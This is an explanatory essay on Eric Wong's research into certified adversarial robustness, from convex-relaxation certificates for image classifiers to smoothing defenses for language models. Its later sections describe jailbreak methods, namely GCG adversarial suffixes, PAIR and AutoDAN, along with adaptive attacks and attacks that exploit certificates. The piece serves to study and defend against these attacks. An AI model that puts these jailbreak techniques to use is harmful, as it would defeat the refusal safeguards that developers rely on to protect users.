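# Eric Wong on how far provable robustness guarantees can support AI safety

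## What does a robustness certificate prove, and what does it cost?

Adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that studies inputs altered on purpose to make a model fail. An altered input is called an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong but a person would judge it the same as the original. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where the alterations can be too small to see. Most defenses are developed by trial and error. Someone builds a classifier that seems harder to fool, and others attack it to find out whether it is. A smaller body of work tries to prove that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. Such a proof for a single input is called a certificate.

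Eric Wong helped start the work on robustness proofs. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Zico Kolter, was a postdoc with Aleksander Madry at MIT, and then joined the University of Pennsylvania.

A 2019 tutorial from Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, demonstrates the problem on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten categories. An ordinary network classifies about 95% of them correctly. The attacker works out whether raising or lowering each color value in an image would worsen the network's answer, then shifts the value by 2/255 in that direction. If a value ends up more than 8/255 from the original, the attacker moves it back to that limit. After twenty rounds, accuracy falls to 0%, although a person looking at an altered photograph of a frog still sees the same frog.

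Researchers write the limit on what the attacker may do as ε, and all the images within that limit form the perturbation set. A certificate covers only that set, so its value depends on how well the set matches real threats. Wong had reservations about that match from the start.

The best-known defense without a proof is adversarial training, in which the developer runs an attack like this one during training and teaches the network the right answers for the attacked images. This makes the network much harder to fool. But the attack doesn't necessarily find the worst image in the perturbation set, so when it fails, a better attack might still succeed.

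### Why Wong wanted proofs

Wong's case starts from the point, made in *The Reliability Stack for Machine Learning*, a research statement from about 2021, that a defender has to stop every adversarial example while an attacker needs to find only one. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes earlier defenses that failed. Distillation worked until Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it, and attackers broke many of the defenses submitted to one leading conference before the reviews were finished.

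A proof would end this cycle, since it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Wong writes that he created the first provably robust network with "unbreakable robustness guarantees", and adds in a footnote that Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang did similar work at the same time. In his thesis, *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks*, Wong (2020) writes that provable defenses could "put an end to this arms race once and for all".

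"Unbreakable" is fair if it is read as a claim only about the perturbation set. Testing also has a slightly better record than the argument suggests. Adversarial training has no proof behind it, but Wong acknowledges in the thesis that it had so far survived the attacks that broke competing defenses. He does not call either approach strictly better and says the choice depends on the needs of the application.

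### How the certificate works

In Wong and Kolter's method the defender takes on the attacker's problem. Consider a network with one hidden layer. It multiplies the image x by a matrix of weights W₁ and adds constants b₁, sets every negative result to zero, then multiplies by W₂ and adds b₂ to get a score for each category. The attacker wants an image x′, with no value more than ε away from the original, that makes this margin as small as possible:

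margin = score of the true category − score of a chosen wrong category

If the smallest achievable margin is above zero for every wrong category, no attack in the perturbation set can change the answer.

Finding that smallest margin exactly is hard because of the ReLU, the step that sets negatives to zero. Everything else is linear, and linear problems are easy. The ReLU has a kink at zero, so every unit whose input might fall on either side of zero adds another pair of cases to check. Exact solvers can do this only for small networks. Wong and Kolter instead compute a number guaranteed to be no larger than the smallest margin. If that number is positive, the smallest margin is too, and the image is safe.

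They get it by giving the attacker more freedom than a real attacker has. Suppose the input ẑ to a unit stays between a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u over the whole perturbation set. If both limits are positive, the unit passes its input through; if both are negative, it outputs zero. Neither case needs approximation. If the range straddles zero, they use the convex relaxation, which replaces the kinked line with the filled triangle whose corners are (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).

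If ℓ = −1 and u = 3, the top edge of the triangle is the line z = 3(ẑ + 1)/4. At input 0, the real unit outputs 0, but the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 0.75.

An invented example shows how that slack can prevent a safe image from being certified. Suppose two such units receive the same input, and one adds to the margin exactly what the other subtracts. In the real network they cancel, whatever the attacker does. The relaxed problem treats them separately, so at input 0 it allows the harmful unit to output 0.75 while the helpful one outputs 0. If the rest of the network supplies a margin of 0.5, the lower bound on the total margin is −0.25, even though the image is safe.

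The same thing happens in the Locus Lab tutorial, where an ordinary small network separates twelve points on a plane into two classes. The relaxation certifies eight of them. For three of the other four, the boundary between the classes runs through the point's perturbation set. The plot shows that the fourth is safe, but the bound is too loose to prove it. A missing certificate therefore doesn't show that an attack would succeed.

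With the triangles in place, the attacker's problem becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve, though far too slowly to repeat for every image and every wrong category during training. Here Wong and Kolter use a fact from optimization theory. Such a program has a partner, its dual, and any admissible solution of the dual, good or bad, gives a value at or below the true minimum. So they skip the solving, pick an admissible solution by a fixed rule, and read off the bound. For one hidden layer it is:

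J = −x·ν₁ − ε‖ν₁‖₁ − b₁·ν₂ − b₂·ν₃ + Σ ℓⱼ[ν₂ⱼ]₊

The ν terms come from one backward pass through the network. This is nearly the same computation as in ordinary training, except that each straddling unit multiplies by the slope u/(u − ℓ), which is 0.75 in the example. The term with ε measures the harm that pixel changes could do if the network had no kinks, and ‖ν₁‖₁ is a sum of absolute values. The last sum covers only the straddling units, and the bracket with the plus sign turns negative numbers into zero. Since ℓ is negative for these units, the sum gives the amount by which the triangles lower the bound. In the invented example it is −1 × 0.75, which matches the drop in the bound.

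The limits ℓ and u also need to be computed. For a unit in the first layer, they are its normal input plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For deeper layers, Wong and Kolter work forward layer by layer, applying the same bound to the network cut off at each unit.

None of this helps an ordinary network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a normally trained network misclassified only 1.07% of unaltered images, but its certified error at ε = 0.1 was 100%. Certified error is the share of test images without a certificate for the right answer, so it is an upper limit on the error that any attack in the set can cause. Wong and Kolter then trained a network to do well on the bound. Standard training software can optimize J, so they used it in place of the network's scores in the training objective, and training found weights that make the bound tight and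 the margins positive. The resulting network misclassified 1.80% of unaltered digits and had a certified error of 5.82%. The strongest attack they tried caused an error of 4.11%, so the true worst case is between 4.11% and 5.82%. In the tutorial, retraining the twelve-point network this way certified all twelve points.

The proof establishes that the network's answer stays constant across the perturbation set. Researchers need labeled test images to check whether that answer is right. On a new image without a label, the method can still flag possible tampering. If every image in the surrounding set gets the same answer, tampering within that set cannot have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The method flags every image altered in this way, but it also flags some harmless ones.

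### What it cost in 2018

Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training. In the worst case, the computation grew with the square of the number of hidden units. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) reduced this to linear growth by estimating the sums that caused it from a few random combinations of their terms. They also extended the bound to networks with skip connections, which are common in modern designs. Their largest network had about 4.2 million parameters. Their experiments went no further than the CIFAR-10 dataset, which they acknowledge in a footnote is ironic for a paper about scaling.

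A bigger network did not reliably help, because the ε term in the objective penalizes large weights so strongly that many of the network's filters shrink to exactly zero. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wong and colleagues' "large" network had a certified error of 83.4%, compared with 79.3% for the small one.

Their remedy was a cascade, a series of networks each trained on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. For each input, the cascade returns the answer of the first network that can certify it. This lowered certified error from 5.8% to 3.1% on MNIST at 0.1, and from an earlier best of 80% to 36.4% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The cascade's ordinary error there was almost as high, at about 36%, compared with about 5% for a standard network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified error was 71%.

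Those cascade figures are not valid guarantees. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that the rule for combining the certificates is unsound, even when each network's own certificates are correct. Suppose that for some image the first network has no certificate and the second certifies "cat", so the cascade answers "cat". For a slightly altered image, the first network may be able to certify "dog". The cascade then answers "dog" because the first network takes priority, and the supposedly certified answer has changed. Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this flaw and ran it on the models Wong and colleagues had released. A cascade of small networks for MNIST, the design behind the 3.1%, had nominal certificates for 96% of the test images but got only 17.5% right under attack. They did not attack the CIFAR-10 cascade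 behind the 36.4%, but it used the same rule they had proved unsound.

The certificates for single networks are still valid, but they show more modest results for 2018. The best certified error for one network was 3.7% on MNIST at 0.1. On CIFAR-10 it was 46.1% at 2/255, with 31.7% ordinary error, and 78.2% at 8/255, with 71.3% ordinary error. A network that misclassifies seven in ten unperturbed images is of no practical use, even with a valid certificate. Adversarial training did far better in tests at 8/255, where the best attacks of the time raised its error to 53%.

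The thesis acknowledges that the method scales to "medium sized" networks, and that it requires a lot of computation and heavy regularization (the pressure on the weights), which can hurt ordinary performance. It also warns that relaxing a network not trained for the purpose is likely to give vacuous results.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the best recent figures for this kind of certificate on CIFAR-10. Its comparison also includes SortNet, an earlier, specially designed network that still leads at the larger limit.

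| Network | Change allowed per color value | Certified error | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, single network | 2/255 | 46.1% | 31.7% |
| Melis and colleagues | 2/255 | 34.9% | 20.8% |
| Wong and colleagues, single network | 8/255 | 78.2% | 71.3% |
| Melis and colleagues | 8/255 | 64.2% | 46.3% |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 59.6% | 45.2% |

Eight years of work cut certified error by 11 points at 2/255 and almost 19 at 8/255, and ordinary error fell as well. Researchers still train networks for a bound, but they have replaced Wong's with a much cruder one, which pushes a range of possible values through each layer. Unexpectedly, training works better with the cruder bound. A tighter relaxation makes the training objective harder to optimize. Current methods combine the crude bound with adversarial training, and a slower verifier then uses tight bounds to check the finished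 network.

Adversarial training has improved faster than certified training. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified networks, the best attack-tested network on CIFAR-10 now reaches 74% robust accuracy, presumably at 8/255, the usual perturbation limit in such tests. Its error is therefore 26%, compared with a best certified error of 59.6%. By this measure, the gap between tested and certified error has grown from about 25 points in 2018 to about 34 now.

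Much of that difference comes from scale. The 74% network was trained on 300 million artificially generated images, while Melis and colleagues used a seven-layer network and the collection's own training images. They also report results for adversarial training with the same small network at 8/255. In that comparison, tested error is 58.0% and certified error is 64.2%, but ordinary accuracy drops from 73.6% to 53.7% with the certificate. More data would also improve certified accuracy, but slowly. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, suspects that ordinary ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at 8/255.

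The restriction to small networks has weakened, at least for one family of designs. A Lipschitz network has a built-in cap on how much its output can change for a given change in the input, so a prediction is certified if its score leads the others by a large enough margin. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such networks to billions of parameters. Its certificates, however, limit the overall (Euclidean) size of a change instead of the change to each value. BRONet, a network of this family from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), has 81.6% ordinary accuracy and 70.6% certified accuracy at a Euclidean size of 36/255. This certified accuracy is not comparable with the much lower figures in the table, which are for limits on the change to each value. A change of Euclidean size 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10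 image, is about 0.65/255 per value. When attackers may change every value by up to 8/255, BRONet classifies 21% of images correctly.

Bounds are still vacuous for networks not trained for certification. When Melis and colleagues ran a modern verifier on their adversarially trained networks, it failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. De Palma tried the first 500 CIFAR-10 images and certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255. These networks hold up well under attack and may well be safe on many of those images, but nobody can prove it in reasonable time.

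Smoothing avoids this obstacle because it uses only the network's outputs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter developed it for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender runs the network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image can shift the vote only by a limited amount, so a large enough majority guarantees that the answer stays the same. This works even for ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs that Wong's method could not handle. However, the guarantee holds only with high probability, because the defender estimates the vote from a sample. Every answer also takes many runs of the network. Wong later applied the same idea to language models.

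## Why does a guarantee against small changes miss many real threats?

A certificate covers a set of images defined by a formula, and real attackers have no reason to stay within that set. Wong lists this among the open problems at the end of his thesis, writing that most attacks on systems in use are not norm-bounded, meaning that they do not keep the size of a change under a fixed limit. He asks whether consumers will care about robustness to invisible changes when visible attacks work so well. Other researchers had already fooled traffic-sign classifiers with graffiti and stickers, and face recognition with patterned eyeglasses.

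Such attacks are hard to put into a formula. The perturbation set has to contain the changes that matter and leave out irrelevant ones. In the eyeglasses study, the researchers paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge which glasses looked realistic. Wong calls it "near impossible to even think about" building a reasonable provable defense on such a definition. Text has the same problem, since nobody has a formula for all the ways to reword a sentence.

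In his research statement, Wong calls this problem "specification" and lists it separately from robustness and debugging. He writes that noise is only a small part of what changes in practice, and that researchers have focused on it because it is simple and accessible. He adds that some real changes may be too complex for people to formalize.

Wong still defends the work on norm-bounded changes, though he concedes in his thesis that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change to be invisible. He argues that people are robust to these small changes, so a classifier with human-level performance must be too, and he calls this robustness "a necessary step". A precisely defined set of allowed changes also lets researchers measure progress, for example by gradually raising the attacker's limit.

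This argument shows that a human-like classifier would have the property, but not that achieving this property first helps achieve the other properties. Wong's own experiments give mixed evidence on whether it does.

### What happens outside the certified set

An attacker can exceed the certified limit without making the change obvious. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, describe an attack that changes an image by much more than the limit but keeps the change smooth and almost free of color shifts, so the result looks like a natural variation in light and shade. The attacker searches for a change that puts the image deep inside a wrong category, where all the neighboring images get the same wrong label, so the defense certifies that label. In one case, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labeled a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius.

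They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained for certificates at 8/255. On average, the smaller networks gave about 33% of the attacked images a wrong label with a certificate, but gave only 28% of unaltered images the right label with one. When they attacked smoothing, the attacked CIFAR-10 images had larger certified radii on average than natural images. The ImageNet results are weaker. At the two higher noise levels, the attacked images had clearly smaller radii than natural images (0.38 against 0.61 at the middle level), so a small radius would have given some warning.

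In his thesis, *Robustness and Understandability of Deep Models*, Ghiasi (2022) writes that even provable defenses "can be broken". The 2020 paper's description of the certificate as "still technically correct" is more accurate. The theorem guarantees the same label for every image within the limit, and all the images that close to the altered swan photograph do get the label "hook". The original photograph is outside that limit.

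This reply is fully adequate for the certified error rates in the previous section, because researchers compute them on unaltered images with known labels. It helps much less if someone wants to use a certificate as a sign that a new image is labeled correctly, because that person sees only the image that arrives and can't tell how far it is from the original. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that gives every image the same label and so could certify all of them. They warn of "security theater" if users overestimate what the guarantee covers.

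A certificate can rule out successful tampering only if attackers have to keep their changes within the certified limit, and nothing forces them to do so when the system is a camera watching a public road. Certifying a different set of changes would only shift the difficulty from proving the guarantee to choosing the right set.

Showing certificates to users also carries a risk. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that uses certificates to guide its search. The attack found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks.

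### Moving brightness between pixels

Wong's first alternative to the usual norms was the Wasserstein distance, which measures the cheapest way to turn one image into another by moving brightness from pixel to pixel. The brightness of each image is scaled to add up to 1. If Πᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between them, then:

distance = the smallest possible value of Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

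Sliding a picture sideways by one pixel can change many color values completely, but it counts as a small change by this measure because nothing moves far. Sliding a whole MNIST digit by one pixel is a change of exactly 1. The largest change allowed in Wong's MNIST tests was 2, so "translations and rotations" here means small ones.

He measured robustness for this set but did not prove it. An attack with a budget of 0.5 fooled an ordinary MNIST classifier half the time. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1, an ordinary network kept 3% accuracy and one trained against the attack kept 76%. A network trained only to be provably robust to changes of up to 2/255 kept 61%, although it classified just 66% of unaltered images correctly. Robustness to small norm-bounded changes carried over in this case, which supports Wong's defense of it.

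His certificates do not carry over to Wasserstein attacks because they start from a separate range of values for each pixel. Even a small Wasserstein budget lets the attacker move all of a single pixel's intensity to its neighbors, or fill it from theirs, so any one pixel can reach its minimum or maximum. The attacker can't do this to every pixel at once, but separate limits for each pixel cannot express a shared budget. The resulting bounds allow for far more than the attacker can do, so they prove nothing. Wong calls this a fundamental obstacle for his own method and for many others that rely on interval bounds.

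### Several norms at once

With Pratyush Maini and Kolter, Wong also tried to defend one network against several kinds of norm-bounded change. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, they gave the attacker three options:

- change every pixel by up to 0.3
- make any change with a Euclidean size of up to 1.5
- make any change whose absolute values add up to at most 12

The first and last of these sets allow different kinds of changes. An attacker can turn twelve black pixels fully white under the last set but not the first. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3, a total of about 235, is allowed under the first but not the last.

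The table shows accuracy on the first 1,000 test images. An image counts as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack of the stated kind.

| Training | Per-pixel limit | Euclidean limit | Limit on the total | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel attacks only | 90.3% | 45.3% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Euclidean attacks only | 0.4% | 87.0% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Examples from all three attacks | 83.7% | 75.0% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
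| Worst of the three for each image | 68.4% | 82.1% | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| Joint attack | 63.7% | 82.6% | 62.3% | 58.7% |

The network in the top row looks very robust until the attacker picks a different norm. Adding examples from all three attacks to the training data helps surprisingly little. Training on the joint attack in the last row works better because that attack mixes the norms within a single search. At each step, the attacker tries one move for each norm and keeps the one that hurts the network most. This training raised accuracy under all three attacks to 58.7%, but lowered accuracy under the per-pixel attack from 90.3% to 63.7%.

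None of these figures is a guarantee. For the network in the top row, the standard gradient-based attack on the total left 51.8% accuracy, while an attack that needs no gradients left 2.4%. The gradient-based attack alone would have made the network look far more robust than it is, and a still stronger attack might lower the 58.7% too. The combined set also excludes graffiti and eyeglasses, because it contains only norm-bounded changes.

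### Learning the set from examples

For changes that nobody can write down, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, propose collecting pairs of images, each pair showing the same thing before and after a change. They train a generator g, a network that takes an image x and a list of numbers z, called a code, and produces an altered image. The perturbation set is everything the generator can produce from codes up to a certain size:

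S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The norm is back, but it now limits the code instead of the pixels. That lets developers reuse adversarial training and smoothing almost unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, they trained the generator on twelve kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption. Adversarial training on the learned set gave 66.1% accuracy under attack at ε = 3.9, the median code size for these corruptions, compared with 37.2% for training directly on the corrupted images and 17.8% for ordinary training. A network trained only against small per-pixel changes reached 50.7%, another sign that norm-bounded robustness can carry over to other kinds of change.

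Those results were measured, but smoothing over the codes also gave certificates that hold with high probability. The best certified accuracy was 39.4% at a limit of 3.9 and zero at 10.2, the 75th percentile. The corruptions differ in code size, so the certificates at 3.9 cover some blur and image compression, but even a limit of 5 leaves out fog, frost and snow.

They ran a similar experiment with photographs of indoor scenes under 25 lighting conditions, where the network had to label the material at each pixel. It labeled 30.7% of pixels correctly under changed lighting, and 12.4% were certifiably correct at the median code size.

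The set that such a certificate covers is itself an estimate. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that a learned set "lacks the mathematical rigor" of earlier ones. They prove that a well-trained generator can produce something close to each changed image in the data, but the certificate covers only what the generator produces. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the average squared error was 0.005. If color values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical gap of about 18/255 per value, more than twice the usual limit of 8/255. The real corrupted photograph can therefore lie outside the certified set even when its nearest generated copy lies inside. Closing that gap would require an additional norm-bounded certificate, at a size where today's certificates do badly.

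The set can also contain too much. Wong and Kolter show that a generator with a tiny average error can still produce something very different for a few codes, and their theorems do not rule this out. At the largest code size in the lighting experiment, attacks began to cast dark shadows that obscured objects. If a network fails on such an image, a person might fail on it too.

A guarantee over a learned set of changes is a proof about the generator that produces them. How well the generator matches real changes has to be measured, and new pairs of images can test this for changes like the ones collected. The approach is therefore more convincing for lighting or blur, which aren't chosen to exploit weaknesses, than for an attacker who can look for a change the generator never learned.

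### Certified defense against patches

Wong's later work on patches comes closest to a proof about a physical attack. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021), which Wong co-wrote at MIT, lets the attacker replace everything inside one small square anywhere in the image. The allowed changes include every pattern that fits in the square, so there is no need to decide which stickers or glasses look realistic, or to train a generator.

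The defense shows the classifier one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time, with the rest hidden, and takes a vote over all the strips. A patch can affect only the strips it touches. If the patch is m pixels wide and each strip is b pixels wide, it touches at most:

Δ = m + b − 1

For a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel strips, Δ is 50. In the worst case, all 50 votes move from the winning category to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 100, so any larger lead is safe. With 224 strips, a vote of 165 to 59 would be enough. The guarantee doesn't depend on chance because the defense uses every strip instead of a random sample.

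Most classifiers are bad at recognizing an image from a strip. A vision transformer splits the image into small squares and can skip the hidden ones, which makes it faster and more accurate at this task. On ImageNet, the largest model had 69.3% ordinary accuracy and 38.3% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image. The best earlier certified accuracy was 26%. Without the defense, the same type of model had 81.8% ordinary accuracy and ran about 33 times faster. Using only every tenth strip removed most of the delay and still gave 36.9% certified accuracy.

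These results are proven for full-size photographs, and they cover changes that anyone can see. But they apply only when the attacker is limited to one patch of a limited size, so they may not cover a sign with stickers on both its left and right edges.

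## What kind of guarantee survives the move to language models?

The patch defense starts from a specific image and a set limit on what the attacker may change, but a defender of a language model usually has neither. The typical attack is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

Many of the earlier methods can't be applied to text because it is discrete. Wong's image certificates rely on ranges of pixel values, but there are no values between the letters "a" and "b". The number of changed characters is also a poor measure of the change in meaning, since replacing "now" with "not" can reverse a sentence and a complete paraphrase can preserve its meaning.

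A chatbot's response also has no label that a certificate could guarantee will stay the same. Many different responses would be acceptable, and no formula determines which ones are harmful. Researchers instead rely on human raters, other language models, or lists of phrases such as "I'm sorry" that usually signal a refusal.

The biggest difference is how much freedom the attacker has. Someone altering a photograph has to stay close to the original, but someone asking a language model for bomb instructions can use any words, set the request in a story or translate it, because the prompt doesn't have to resemble an original.

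### Voting over damaged copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, made the problem manageable by starting with one family of attacks. The best known is GCG, which Andy Zou, Kolter and others developed. It appends a seemingly nonsensical suffix to a harmful request, using the model's gradients to search for the suffix most likely to make the model begin its response with something like "Sure, here's how".

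GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, two open models from 2023. But its suffixes were fragile. Changing a tenth of a suffix's characters at random could bring the success rate below 1%.

SmoothLLM turns this into a defense, using the idea behind smoothing for images:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
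2. Run the model on every copy, and let an automated judge decide whether each response is a jailbreak.
3. Take a vote, with ties counting as safe, and return one of the responses on the winning side.

The changes apply to the whole prompt, because the defender doesn't know where a suffix begins or whether there is one. The method needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals. With more than six copies, it brought GCG's success rate below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. With two copies and 10% of characters changed, the rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. The defender does far less work than the attacker, because GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix.

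Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense. GCG needs gradients, which the defense's vote doesn't provide, so they attacked a stand-in that alters tokens (the word fragments a model reads). The resulting suffixes did no better against the real defense than ordinary ones. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed direct attack would be.

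SmoothLLM helped less against PAIR, an attack Wong co-developed in which one language model rewrites the entire request until another complies. The defense halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

Damaging every prompt also makes answers to harmless ones worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. Heavier changes can also make the judge misclassify replies. With 20% of characters changed, the model often replied that the prompt made no sense, and the judge counted this as a jailbreak because the reply contained none of the listed refusal phrases.

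Robey and colleagues describe a variant that restores ordinary performance by returning the model's response to the original prompt when the vote comes out safe. Taken literally, this rule would release a harmful response whenever an attack works on the original prompt but fails on the damaged copies. They report that the variant remained robust, so the description probably leaves out a step.

### What the SmoothLLM certificate assumes

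The certificate gives the probability that the defense defeats a particular suffix attack. Let α be the chance that one randomly changed copy does so. The copies are independent, because the defender draws the changes separately for each, so the vote works like a series of tosses of a biased coin:

P(defense succeeds) = Σ (N choose t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With five copies and α = 0.8, the probabilities that exactly three, four and five copies defeat the attack are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so a majority defeats it with a probability of about 0.94. Voting helps only if α is above one half. At α = 0.4, a majority of five copies defeats the attack with probability 0.32, lower than the 0.4 for a single copy.

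To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix change and succeeds if fewer do. Then α is the chance that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix.

The prompts they generated for Llama 2 had 168 characters on average, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt means changing 16 characters, of which about nine fall in the suffix. The formula then gives:

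| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | One copy defeats it | A majority of five defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 78% | 93% |
| 12 | 9% | under 1% |

The defense is identical in all three rows. The guarantee goes from near certainty to almost nothing because a number describing the attack changes, and that number can't be derived from the proof.

Smoothing for images needs no such number, because its guarantee covers every sufficiently small change, however the attacker found it. The SmoothLLM certificate depends on a premise about how fragile the attack is. Robey and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption and use it mainly to choose the number of copies and the amount of damage. But an attacker can search for suffixes that survive more changes, and Robey and colleagues expect future research to look for such "robust attacks". The certificate also doesn't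 cover PAIR, which has no suffix, so the results against it are only test results.

### Replacing the assumption with measurements

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, argue that the k-unstable assumption rarely holds. They changed more and more characters in attack prompts for Llama 2 and Vicuna and measured how often the attacks still worked. The success rate never dropped abruptly to zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with the changes scattered at random, it followed this curve:

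success rate ≈ 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The last term is a floor, meaning that about 1.3% of attacks keep working no matter how many characters change. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and levelled off higher, as one would expect from prompts that rely on their meaning.

A smooth average doesn't strictly refute the assumption, since each suffix could have its own sharp threshold and the average over hundreds would still be smooth. The judge's mistakes may also account for part of the floor. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's explanation of the curve is a stronger objection to the assumption. They think an attack depends on a few critical characters, in which case it matters which characters change as well as how many, and no single k describes the attack.

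They call the original assumption "overly conservative", but that is true only below k, where it counts every attack as a success. Above k it counts every attack as a failure, which is too optimistic and inflates the guarantee.

Their replacement, called (k, ε)-unstable, allows the attack to succeed with probability at most ε once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, so ε is now a probability. If a company accepts ε = 0.05, it can use k = 6 for Llama 2, where the curve drops below 5%. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, if 10% of characters are changed, each copy then defeats the attack with probability at least 0.93. A vote over ten copies defeats it more than 99.9% of the time.

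That figure is only as reliable as the 5% it is based on, which comes from particular attacks on a model with seven billion parameters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense, and they say the curve must be refitted for every combination of model and attack. If someone finds sturdier suffixes than the ones they measured, the true ε will be higher and the certificate will be wrong, but the calculation won't reveal the error. Wong originally wanted proofs because they cover attacks nobody has invented yet. This certificate is more realistic than the first one, but it doesn't cover those attacks.

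### Rewording the prompt

Changing a few letters does little to a prompt that works through its meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), which Wong co-wrote, therefore has the language model reword the copies instead. The seven kinds of rewording are correcting the spelling, changing the tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. The defense then takes a vote as before.

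Different attacks need different rewordings. Correcting the spelling breaks up a GCG suffix but barely changes a fluent PAIR prompt. Summarizing a PAIR prompt can remove the made-up story it puts around a request, such as a world where mail fraud is legal. Ji and colleagues trained a small network to choose the rewording for each prompt, and it learned to use summaries and reformatting more often for attacks and lighter edits more often for harmless prompts.

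The table gives their results for Vicuna. The attacks ran directly against each defended model. The AutoDAN attack gradually refines jailbreaks written by people. The last column is the share of harmless instructions for which the response met all the stated requirements.

| Defense | PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN succeeds | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 90% | 46.8% |
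| SmoothLLM (scattered changes) | 48% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Semantic smoothing (learned choice) | 34% | 42% | 44.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 28% | 60% | 22.9% |

Semantic smoothing beats SmoothLLM in every column and reduces ordinary performance very little. The tests used only 50 harmful requests, so each request accounts for two percentage points, but the gaps between these two defenses are much larger than that.

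Ji and colleagues offer no certificate, and it is hard to see how they could adapt SmoothLLM's. That proof depends on ignoring meaning and counting the ways random changes can fall on a suffix. The defense improved when it began to work with meaning, but nobody can count the paraphrases that would break an attack, and the attacker's text may also influence the language model that writes them.

Aounon Kumar and others developed erase-and-check, which offers a different compromise. The version Ji and colleagues tested removes tokens one at a time from the end of the prompt and has a language model judge whether each remaining piece is harmful. If the attacker has added a suffix of up to about 20 tokens, one of those pieces is the bare request, so the attack can succeed only if the model fails to recognize that request as harmful. This argument holds even if the suffix isn't fragile, but it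 requires a reliable filter. Every extra check is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt, which helps explain the low figure in the last column. The argument doesn't cover prompts that the attacker has rewritten entirely.

### From attacks to reasoning

Wong's group has since proved some results about questions with more exact definitions. In *Logicbreaks*, Xue, Khare and colleagues (2024) study rules of the form "if P and Q, then R", where logic defines what counts as a violation. They prove that a small, idealized language model can follow such rules correctly, and that an attacker can still add text that makes it drop a fact, fail to apply a rule or reach a conclusion that doesn't follow. The second result shows that attacks work, so it offers no protection against them. Xue and colleagues found similar patterns in jailbreaks of real language models, but they say the theory doesn't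 establish how those models behave.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a later method, ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), to look for mistakes in the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before answering. ARES comes with a guarantee that users can actually compute and that involves no attacker.

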